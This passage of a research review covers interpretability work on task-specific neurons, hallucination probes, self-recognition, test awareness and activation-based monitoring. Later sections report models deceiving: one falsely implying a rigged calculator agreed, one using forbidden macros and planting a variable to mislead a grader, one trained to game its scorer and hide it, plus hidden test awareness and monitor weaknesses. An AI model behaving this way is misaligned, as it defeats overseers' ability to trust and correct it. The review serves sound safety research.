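The researchers also ran a cross-task ablation test to check whether the shared neurons matter, which the overlaps alone can't show. They took the top neurons for one task, such as multiplication, and gave the model a prompt from another task, such as "86 + 15 =". They then replaced those neurons' activations with their values on "86 + 16 =". If the model now ranks 102 above 101, the multiplication neurons must also carry information that the model uses for addition.

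Removing one task's neurons lowered accuracy on another task by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The two tasks were always different, so the larger drop shows that related tasks depend on some of the same neurons.

| Domain | Number of tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
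|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning tasks make up about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, which raises the overall average drop. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points. Some formal tasks are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the ablation effects was not statistically significant.

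The size of the drop also depends heavily on what replaces the original activations. The table shows the drops within each domain for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Domain | Value on alternative prompt | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

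Values from the alternative prompt do more damage than zeros do because they are evidence for the wrong answer. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score for the right answer, and each would subtract 1 with its value from the alternative prompt. Swapping six of them changes the total from 10 to −2, so the model answers wrongly. Setting the same six to zero leaves a total of 4, so the model still answers correctly. The large drops from swapping show that the neurons carry relevant information, but the smaller drops from zeroing suggest that the model can often answer correctly without them.

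However, the difference between domains remained with all three methods. Replacing the activations of a domain's neurons with averages or zeros lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points.

### Controls for wording and meaning

Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials, so the neurons might respond to the subject of a prompt rather than the kind of reasoning it requires. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

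They first repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. On the language tasks, GPT-2 answered both prompts correctly in 77% of pairs. On the three kinds of reasoning it managed 3% to 9%, compared with 25% for guessing, because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. The overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap between them, but this came mainly from the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the evidence for any difference was borderline.

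This is good evidence that the prompts and the scoring method don't create the four domains by themselves, but weaker evidence about meaning. GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it probably also represents what the prompts mean less well. If a model hardly responds to the difference between two prompts, its attribution scores may be mostly noise.

The researchers also measured how similar the tasks' prompts were, using four methods that range from counting words to SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. They sorted the tasks into four groups by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, neuron overlap scored 0.78. SBERT scored 0.39, and the other three prompt measures scored between 0.04 and 0.36.

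They then tested whether being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after accounting for the similarity of the prompts. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient for being in the same domain was 0.38 to 0.47 with the three simpler measures and only 0.14 with SBERT. SBERT represents meaning best of the four, so an even better measure might reduce the coefficient further.

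The format of the prompts may also help explain why physical reasoning had the highest overlap with other domains. The prompts for seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks include two solved examples before the question. Comparing the physical tasks with those three social tasks, and separately with the other six, would help show whether the format matters.

A more direct test would keep the text the same and change the question. For example, the same story about Ali dropping a glass could come before a question about Ali's feelings, whether the glass breaks, or the right form of a verb. If the top neurons still divided into the same domains, differences in the text could not explain the division.

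### Which neurons recur from one example to the next

Han and colleagues added up the scores over all of a task's examples, so their results don't show how often the same neurons were important on individual examples. Li and Subramani measured this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, two sets of science exam questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), finding an object's colour in a passage, and completing sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Ann gave a book to".

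For each example, they used two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to select the top 10% of neurons. They separately selected the top 10% of larger components, which are attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) and whole MLP blocks. They then kept the recurring parts, which are the neurons or components selected for at least half of a task's examples. "Reuse" in the table is the share of an example's selected parts that are recurring. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own recurring parts, minus the average drop from ablating those of the other five tasks. "Effect beyond control" is the extra loss of accuracy compared with ablating random parts, as a share of the original accuracy.

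| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Effect beyond control | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The components recurred from example to example, but removing another task's components harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own. The neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few recurred across examples.

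At least in the Gemma models, the high reuse and low specificity of components both follow from dividing the model into such large pieces. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks of 9,216 neurons each. The top 10% is 24 components, and with EAP-IG nearly all of these were MLP blocks. Even if each example used 24 of the 26 blocks at random, every block would be on about 92% of the lists, and reuse would be 100%. Removing most of a model's MLP blocks would also ruin almost any task, so specificity would be low.

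The neurons' low reuse needs a different explanation, and the sentence completion results suggest one. Ablating the recurring neurons for this task did not change accuracy. Li and Subramani also removed sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons in the one model they tested. Removing the 256 recurring features also left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ between examples.

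That seems reasonable, since a model has to treat "Tom" and "Ann" differently to give different answers. So a task can depend on neurons that vary with the input, rather than on one fixed set. The same could be true of arithmetic, if the model uses different neurons for different digits.

The number of recurring neurons also varied a lot. With EAP-IG in Gemma 2 2B, each example's list contained about 24,000 neurons. Around 6,900 recurred for the colour questions, which all follow one format, but only about 170 did for ARC Challenge, which covers many areas of science. Even so, removing the recurring neurons for ARC Challenge lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, by at least 61% of the original accuracy.

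### When attribution methods disagree

The two attribution methods often selected different parts of the model for the same task. Their lists of recurring components had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, and their lists of recurring neurons 0.16. EAP-IG's component lists for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method changed the component lists more than the choice of task did.

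Both methods are meant to correct for gradients that change between the two prompts. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the alternative prompt and the original. In the earlier example, where m stops rising once the activation reaches 1, five evenly spaced points starting from the alternative value would be 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradients there are 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, which average 2.4. Multiplying by the change in activation, 2, gives a score of 4.8, fairly close to the true effect of 4.

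RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats some parts of the calculation as constant, such as the attention weights between tokens. For a curved function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the gradient. At the original activation of 2, the output is 4, so the ratio is 2 and the score is 2 × 2 = 4, which is exactly right. At the alternative value of 0, RelP uses the gradient and gives a score of 8. Li and Subramani applied RelP to the alternative prompt, which could explain part of the disagreement.

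The ablations don't clearly show which method is better, because removing either set of neurons had almost the same effect on accuracy and similar specificity, even though the two sets overlapped little. There may be several groups of neurons whose removal is enough to damage the same task, so a group found by one method may not be the task's only signature.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with a relative of EAP-IG in Llama 3.1 8B and found that RelP needed fewer neurons. Their task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They chose neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs. They measured how well the chosen neurons, the circuit, worked alone by

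faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average activation. If m is 5 for the full model, 4.8 with only the circuit and 0 with no neurons, the faithfulness is 0.96. They also ran the opposite test, replacing the circuit's activations with averages and leaving the rest alone.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, though the researchers counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. A short list chosen from one set of sentences also worked on new ones, which is stronger evidence that the same neurons recur than the 4% reuse suggests. But every new sentence followed a familiar pattern, and these tests don't show whether the neurons also matter for other tasks.

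Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, the model has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with high scores on the Dallas question and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. Suppressing the two they associated with Texas made the model name the capitals of other states.

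One neuron seemed to help the model with one step of the task, naming a capital. Multiplying its activation by various factors between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So at least one important neuron recurred across the task, whereas the Texas neurons would presumably matter only for cities in Texas. A list for the whole task would therefore contain some neurons that matter on nearly every question and others that matter on only a few.

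### Legal reasoning and neurons that every task needs

In Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, the scoring method does not use pairs of prompts. The researchers multiplied each activation by the derivative of the correct answer's probability,

score_i = z_i × ∂P/∂z_i

which estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Unlike attribution patching, this method can give a high score to a neuron that has the same activation on every prompt.

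They studied seven models and seven tasks: three sets of legal questions from China, the United States and Switzerland, plus mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. In three models, including Gemma 3 12B, this mostly harmed only the task the neurons came from. In the two Qwen3 models it disabled nearly every task, and the results for the other two models were in between.

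Some neurons were on the lists for all seven tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had 2,055 of these shared neurons among the 5,570 on each list, while Qwen3-8B had only 316 among 5,529 and GPT-OSS-20B had none. When the researchers excluded the shared neurons, removing the rest of a task's list harmed only that task in all seven models. So in Qwen3-8B, the 316 shared neurons may have been enough to hide the task-specific effects of the others. This is plausible, since Qin and colleagues disabled much larger models by removing fewer than ten neurons.

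The accuracy scores also depend on whether the model gives its answer in the expected form. The common-sense questions have two options, so a model that had lost only its common sense could still get about half of them right by guessing. Removing the selected neurons lowered Llama's accuracy on these questions from 83% to zero, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

Removing random neurons also raised some scores. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the Swiss legal questions rose from 14% to 44%, which is unlikely to reflect better legal reasoning. The lists of neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively heavily, and removing the neurons on one list tended to harm performance on the other legal tasks too. This is some evidence that the same neurons help with legal questions from several countries, but they could be helping the model to answer in the right format.

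Han and colleagues largely avoided this problem by checking which of two given answers the model assigned a higher probability. Li and Subramani counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's most likely next token out of its whole vocabulary, so some of the drops in accuracy they measured could also come from changes in format.

### How both results can be right

The results from the large and small models partly agree. Both Han and colleagues and Li and Subramani found that unrelated tasks depend on mostly different neurons. Only Li and Subramani measured whether a task uses the same neurons from one example to the next, which is where the results appear to conflict. The two studies' methods also differ in several ways.

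| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 2.6 to 4 billion parameters |
| Tasks | 46 in four domains | 6, mostly unrelated |
| Tokens scored | Last token of the prompt | All tokens |
| Neurons kept | Top 0.1% by total score | Top 10% for each example, if in at least half of the lists |
| Main ablation | Value on the alternative prompt | Zero |

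The most important difference is probably how they combined the examples. Suppose neuron A scores 0.5 on every example, while neuron B scores 10 on one example in ten and 0 on the rest. Their average scores are 0.5 and 1, so a ranking by total score puts B first. But B appears on at most a tenth of the lists of top neurons for individual examples, so a rule that requires neurons to recur across lists excludes it. The top neurons for addition in the large models could therefore include many that matter only for certain numbers.

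Removing one task's top neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9 points, so some of those neurons must be useful for more than a few particular examples.

The results also look further apart than they are because the studies kept different shares of neurons. The 3.9% reuse figure is a share of a list that contains a tenth of the model's neurons, so the reused neurons make up about 0.4% of the whole model. That is about four times the 0.1% that Han and colleagues kept. Even if reuse in their models were just as low, all the neurons they kept could be recurring ones.

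A list of the top 10% probably includes many neurons with weak effects, and these may vary more between examples. The EAP-IG results for addition in Gemma 2 2B fit this explanation, because the shorter lists had a larger share of recurring neurons. About 850 neurons (3.5%) recurred when each list contained 24,000, and about 350 (15%) recurred when each contained 2,400.

Shorter lists of neurons also made the tasks look more distinct in both experiments. In the large models, the top 0.05% of neurons overlapped 5.4 times as much within domains as between them, but the top 5% overlapped only 1.4 times as much. In the small models, the specificity gap with EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when the lists grew from 10% to 30% of the neurons.

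Scoring every token may reduce reuse further, since the tokens include names, numbers and other words that differ between examples. The model's activations may be more similar across examples at the last token, because the model is about to answer.

Whether a neuron counts as "specific" depends on which tasks are compared. Addition and multiplication are both formal reasoning, so neurons that serve both are evidence of a shared domain in the large models, though they would be evidence against specificity in a test for neurons that serve addition alone. Li and Subramani's tasks included only one closely related pair, the two sets of science questions, and the neuron lists for these overlapped.

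Model size could matter too, because a larger model may have room for more specialised neurons. Li and Subramani say that the trade-off between recurrence and specificity might disappear at larger scale. However, the division between domains did not get steadily clearer with size across the six large models. The overlap ratio was highest (5.9) in a model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 3.5 in both the 24-billion model and one of the 70-billion models, and 4.3 in the largest.

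The type of ablation explains some of the differences in effect size, but the main conclusions don't depend on it. Domains remained distinct in Qwen2.5-32B whether activations were replaced with zeros or averages. When Li and Subramani used averages, the specificity gaps for neurons rose slightly, to 36.1 and 30.7 points, while those for components stayed small.

### An experiment that would decide

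The most useful experiment would measure how often the same neurons recur across a task's examples in the large models. For each of the 46 tasks, researchers could list the top 0.1% of neurons at the last token of each example and compare these lists with the one based on total scores. They could then split the total-score list into neurons that appear in the lists for at least half of the examples and neurons that do not, and ablate equal numbers from each group.

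The test would need new examples of the same task, other tasks in the same domain and tasks in other domains. If removing the recurring neurons caused most of the damage within the domain, on both the original task and the others, but did little damage in other domains, those neurons would be a reliable signature of the domain. If removing them mainly damaged the original task, they would be a signature of that task. But if removing the neurons that rarely recur did most of the damage, the total scores would combine many different groups of neurons, each important for only a few examples.

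It would be worth running the experiment with both attribution methods and more than one kind of ablation. Scoring all tokens as well as the last one would show whether token position makes the difference, and repeating everything in the small models would show whether model size does. The tasks should include pairs with the same text but different questions, because otherwise even neurons that recur on every example could be responding to the subject of the text.

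## Telling behaviours apart within the same task

A model can answer a question correctly once and invent an answer to the same question the next time. Because the topic, wording and format are identical, any difference in the activations has to come from how the model responds.

The cleanest design is to sample many answers to each question and compare the good and bad answers to the same question. Studies of hallucination often use a weaker design. Cavus and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong. No question has both labels, so a probe could do well by detecting obscure questions, however the model answers them. They also counted refusals as wrong, so a question that the model answered with "I don't know" ten times would have gone into the hallucination group.

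### AUC and rare behaviours

Most of these studies report the AUC (area under the curve, also called AUROC). This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the behaviour than to a random example without it. Suppose three invented answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. An invented answer can be paired with a true one in nine ways, and it scores higher in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly.

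The AUC doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can mislead about how a probe would perform in use. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the cases of a behaviour and raises a false alarm on 1% of other answers. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 answers, 100,000 answers contain 100 cases, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 answers, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

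This matters a great deal for behaviours that may be rare, such as deliberate deception, but hardly at all for wrong answers to trivia questions, which are common.

### Hallucination probes on new questions

To find their hallucination neurons, Gao and colleagues measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model wrote the answer. They labelled responses by whether the answer was correct, then trained a probe on general trivia alone, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. This left at most 0.035% of the neurons in each of six models. The table shows the probe's accuracy, averaged over the six models.

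| Questions | Selected neurons | Same number of random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Web questions | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| Biomedical questions | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Questions about things that do not exist | 80.9% | 62.3% |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 10 percentage points on the web and biomedical questions, which is a fairly good result for a probe trained on neither. The last row is harder to interpret. Any confident answer about something that doesn't exist counts as a hallucination, so the faithful responses are presumably those in which the model declines to answer. A reader could tell hallucinations from faithful responses by the text alone. Accuracy also varies widely around the average, from 43.1% in Llama 3.1 8B to 96.7% in Llama 3.3 70B, and in Mistral 7B even random neurons reached 80.9%.

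Cavus and colleagues trained separate probes for Gemma 3 4B on three of these kinds of question. The AUC was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web questions. Each probe also did better than chance on the other two kinds, but the probes used mostly different neurons. Those for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons out of 14, and those for biomedical and web questions shared none.

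In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether probes that detect hallucinations from neuron activity still work when the task changes as well as the topic. They gave five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. The probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probes lost nearly four fifths of their advantage over guessing when the dataset changed.

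| Training dataset | AUC on same dataset | Best AUC on another | Worst AUC on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.861 | 0.634 (moral) | 0.510 (code) |
| Legal | 0.796 | 0.698 (science) | 0.517 (code) |
| Financial | 0.811 | 0.602 (moral) | 0.494 (code) |
| Science | 0.802 | 0.722 (legal) | 0.523 (code) |
| Moral | 0.846 | 0.618 (financial) | 0.530 (code) |
| Code | 0.585 | 0.542 (science) | 0.470 (trivia) |

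Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each kind of knowledge has its own hallucination neurons. That may be true, but several of the datasets they used don't really test for hallucination. In the financial questions, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code questions, it judges whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong answer to either is a mistake, but not a made-up fact.

The kind of mistake could also differ between datasets. If a model answers "yes" too often on one dataset and "no" too often on another, a neuron that tracks "yes" would predict wrong answers on the first and right answers on the second. This could explain why some AUCs were far below 0.5, such as 0.21 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral questions. Some test sets were also tiny, with as few as 26 examples. Format may matter too, because probes transferred best between the legal and science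 questions, which are both multiple choice.

The probes in these experiments therefore worked moderately well on new topics when the task was still to answer a short factual question, but poorly when the task changed.

### What hallucination neurons respond to

Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and tested the models with questions based on a false premise (such as one about cats' feathers), passages containing false information, users who disputed a correct answer, and harmful requests. The models generally went along with the user more often as the factor increased, though not every increase had this effect. The researchers suggest that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, and that inventing an answer is one form of it.

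If so, the name "hallucination neurons" is misleading, because a model that complies with a harmful request may be giving accurate information. The neurons would predict hallucination on trivia questions because a model that lacks the answer can either say so or comply by making one up.

The effect on factual accuracy is much smaller. When Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the neurons they had selected, the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling the neurons' activations had no larger effect. Cavus and colleagues reported a 2.4-point fall in trivia accuracy, but silencing random neurons in the same layers caused a 1.4-point fall. Silencing neurons that cause hallucination would be expected to raise accuracy. It may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues also silenced neurons whose activity predicts correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only neurons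 whose activity predicts hallucination.

### Correct answers and uncertain ones

Comparing many answers to a single question removes the problem of obscure questions. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses from small reasoning models to each problem in several maths, science and programming tests. They counted a neuron as active in a response if it was among the roughly 500 that contributed most to at least one token. On competition maths, correct responses had fewer active neurons than incorrect ones, and their sets of active neurons were more alike.

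The researchers tested whether this is useful by using it to choose one of the 64 responses without knowing the right answer. In one method, they chose the response with the fewest active neurons. In another, they chose the response whose neurons had the highest Jaccard overlap with those of its closest neighbours. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Majority voting is not possible for the programming tests, because two correct programs can look different.

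| Test | Average response | Majority vote | Fewest neurons | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 66.3% | 68.2% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.0% | – | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.9% | – | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 84.6% | – | 83.8% | 86.0% |

On the 60 maths problems, both methods got about six more right than an average response would, but a majority vote did slightly better. Responses that reach the same answer probably also contain similar text, so the overlap between their active neurons may largely reproduce the vote. On all three programming tests, the response that activated the fewest neurons was worse than an average one.

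It also isn't clear what the number of neurons measures. Every token contributes about 500, so the total depends on the response's length and how much the active neurons change between tokens. Chen and colleagues still found a difference when they compared responses after the same number of tokens, so length can't be the only explanation. But the difference could come from the incorrect responses using more varied words, because the researchers measured each neuron's contribution to the particular token the model wrote. Counting the distinct words in each response would be an easy way to check this.

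The number of neurons also rose with the model's uncertainty, measured by how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. Models are wrong more often when they are uncertain, so the neuron count could be an indirect measure of uncertainty. A better test would compare correct and incorrect responses with equal uncertainty.

The researchers also tried choosing a response after only 32 tokens, before a reasoning model could have made much progress on a hard problem. On the maths problems, accuracy was still 80.0% to 81.7%, but that is only three or four more correct answers than average. In another model, three of the four selection methods did worse than an average response on the science questions. These results are too little evidence that correctness is visible so early.

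### Predicting a change of category

Uncertainty may also explain the signatures of semantic search that Leckie and colleagues found in models listing animals. They generated 100 lists with each of five models and counted a switch whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. They then trained a probe to tell switches from other steps using the residual stream. They kept whole categories out of its training data so that it couldn't succeed by learning, for example, that sharks often follow lions.

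In Gemma 2 9B, the AUC reached 0.72 at the token just before a switch and 0.87 at the switch itself. These are the best results over about 20 layers, so they are slightly inflated. The 0.87 is less impressive because the model has already produced the new animal by then, and someone with a list of categories could identify every switch by comparing the last two names. The 0.72 is more interesting because nothing in the text shows yet whether the next animal will belong to the same category.

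At switches, the models also gave lower probabilities to the animals they named, so the probe could be detecting that the model has no obvious next animal. Comparing the probe with the next-token probabilities alone would help show how much the activations add.

However, Leckie and colleagues have more specific evidence. Using the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from the middle layers, they listed the 25 most strongly represented concepts at each step. They counted how many were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. Switches became more likely as this count fell. In three of the four models they tested this way, the count predicted switches better than the number of unnamed animals in the whole category. Before the model switched, the label for the new category, such as "water", also became more strongly represented, and it rose more than the other labels.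 General uncertainty would not explain that difference.

They also steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its residual stream while it wrote its list. This raised the share of steps that were switches from 29% to 70%. Subtracting the direction lowered it to 7%. Random directions of the same size had less effect. In one of the published lists, apparently from steering against switches, the model stopped switching but named cows, pigs and goats over and over instead of doing the task properly.

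### Whether steering settles the question

Steering shows that a direction can change a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses this direction to produce it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this distinction on two simple tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They compared each steering vector with the natural difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples.

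The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the natural size, steering had almost no effect. Replacing the activation in that layer with the one from the correct prompt also did very little. So, at least in these two cases, steering produced the right behaviour without recreating the state that normally leads to it. The researchers had chosen both cases because steering worked well in them.

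For most of their models, Leckie and colleagues used vectors half as long as the average activation. They didn't compare this length with the natural difference in activation between switching and staying. Repeating the experiment with vectors the size of that difference would show whether the model's own activity along this direction is enough to cause a switch.

Shih and colleagues also give an example of stronger evidence. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the model's internal representation of the current state without changing the text. If the model uses this representation, it should apply the next move to the edited state, so the result should depend on what that move is. It did so in 80% to 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Few behaviours have such exact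 rules, so this kind of test is difficult to run for hallucination or deception.

### Models that recognise their own text

The highest AUCs in this area come from work on whether a model's activations distinguish text it wrote from text people wrote. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) took 8,192 short BBC news articles, each with a human-written summary, and had four models summarise them too. They then ran each model's summaries and the human ones back through that model, averaged the activations over all tokens, and trained a probe to tell the two sources apart. Even without the article in the input, the probes reached AUCs of 0.986 to 0.9999. Perplexity did no better than about chance in the same setting, with AUCs of 0.32 to 0.52.

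The probe clearly detects something, but it may not be authorship by this particular model. The researchers compared each model's text only with human text, so the probe could be relying on any feature common to AI writing, or on BBC house style. It worked about equally well at nearly every layer after the first, which suggests that fairly simple features of the text could be enough. Comparing each model's summaries with other models' summaries of the same articles would test self-recognition better. Unlike the hallucination probes, though, this one generalised well to new subjects when trained on only some kinds of news.

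Ardoin and colleagues then created a signature on purpose. They made two copies of a model and added a different random vector, with only 0.3% of its numbers non-zero, to each copy's activations as it wrote. Both copies answered the same prompts, and a small classifier had to identify which copy had written a text from the activations that text later produced in the model.

On prompts that were not in its training data, the classifier's F1 score on whole texts was 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and about 84% to 85% for Llama 3.2 1B. Topic and task can't explain the result, because the random vector was the only systematic difference between the copies. The experiment shows that activations can carry a reliable signature of how a text was produced when the prompts contain no clues to it. However, the researchers added this signature themselves and knew exactly what it was.

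### Awareness of being tested

Researchers can't directly check whether a model has recognised that it is being tested, as they can check whether an answer is true. They can use a model's written statement that it suspects a test as a label, but this misses the more worrying cases, in which the model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used their own method to translate Claude Opus 4.6's activations into text. For each transcript, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if at least one description referred to a test.

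By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed test awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned a test. In one evaluation, the model discovers that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. It didn't, and its written reasoning contained no sign of suspicion, but the descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

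As a control, the group examined 50 transcripts of employees using Claude for programming. Two of them (4%) counted as aware, but both conversations were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions reflected the topic rather than a belief that the model was being tested. The rule is also very sensitive to occasional mistakes. Because it needs only one hit among a transcript's 50 descriptions, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per description would be enough to produce the same 4%.

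The researchers had no true labels, so they checked whether their measure changed when it should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some differences were small enough to be noise. They also took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested and on a similar prompt that did not. Steering the model towards this direction raised the measure, and steering it away lowered the measure.

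These results are encouraging, but neither fully separates a model's suspicion that it is being tested from the things that usually accompany it. Rewriting an exam question removes the exam format, which a model could represent without concluding anything about its own situation. The steering direction comes from telling the model about a test, which may differ from the model working out for itself that it is in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because it used 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand, and these often missed the relevant part.

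The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a source that the text never mentions. General themes were more often right than specific claims, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often right than those that appeared once.

### Deception

Deception is even harder to label, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model represents it as false. Researchers could get clear labels by instructing a model to lie, but a probe trained on those examples might detect the instruction or the role-play instead. It could then miss a model that deceives without being told to. Examples of unprompted deception avoid this problem, but they are rare and often hard to interpret.

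Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 as though the calculator had agreed. Descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. Another method supported this by tracing the answer mainly to a result the model had worked out before using the calculator. A detector that reacted to any mention of deception would have raised an alarm here, and it is debatable whether that alarm would have been right.

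A second case looks more like deliberate deception. Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a variable stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, although the model's written output did not mention this.

The group also tested a model whose hidden motive they knew. Researchers had trained this version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model sometimes discovered the motive with the help of the translated activations, without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the translations came from a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. Translations from a later layer mentioned particular habits,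 such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to use.

### Monitoring models in use

AI companies have a growing reason to monitor activations, because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used translated activations in auditing Claude models before release, to generate hypotheses that are then tested with other methods. In future audits, they plan to check whether models are aware that they are being tested but don't say so.

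Simpler signals, such as single neurons, may also be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in openly available models by the passages that activate them most and by what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, without training on labelled examples, but usually less well than trained classifiers. This is an easier problem than finding a hidden motive, because harmfulness is often visible in the text itself.

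When a behaviour is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 involved the behaviour and a monitor caught every case, but had a false-alarm rate of 4%, as in the programming transcripts, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Checking every alarm with a second detector can remove most of the false ones, but only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In the earlier example, with 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, a second detector of the same quality would then leave about 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones. If both detectors respond to the topic of a conversation, they will raise false alarms on the same conversations, and the second check will remove far fewer of them.

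## Whether the same signatures recur across networks and during training

A company might find a few hundred neurons that reliably indicate when its language model is deceiving someone, and build a monitor that reads them. If the company then fine-tunes the model or trains a new one, deception may involve different neurons, and the monitor could miss it without any sign of failure. A signature that changes whenever the network is trained is still useful for studying one finished model, but researchers would have to find it again after each round of training.

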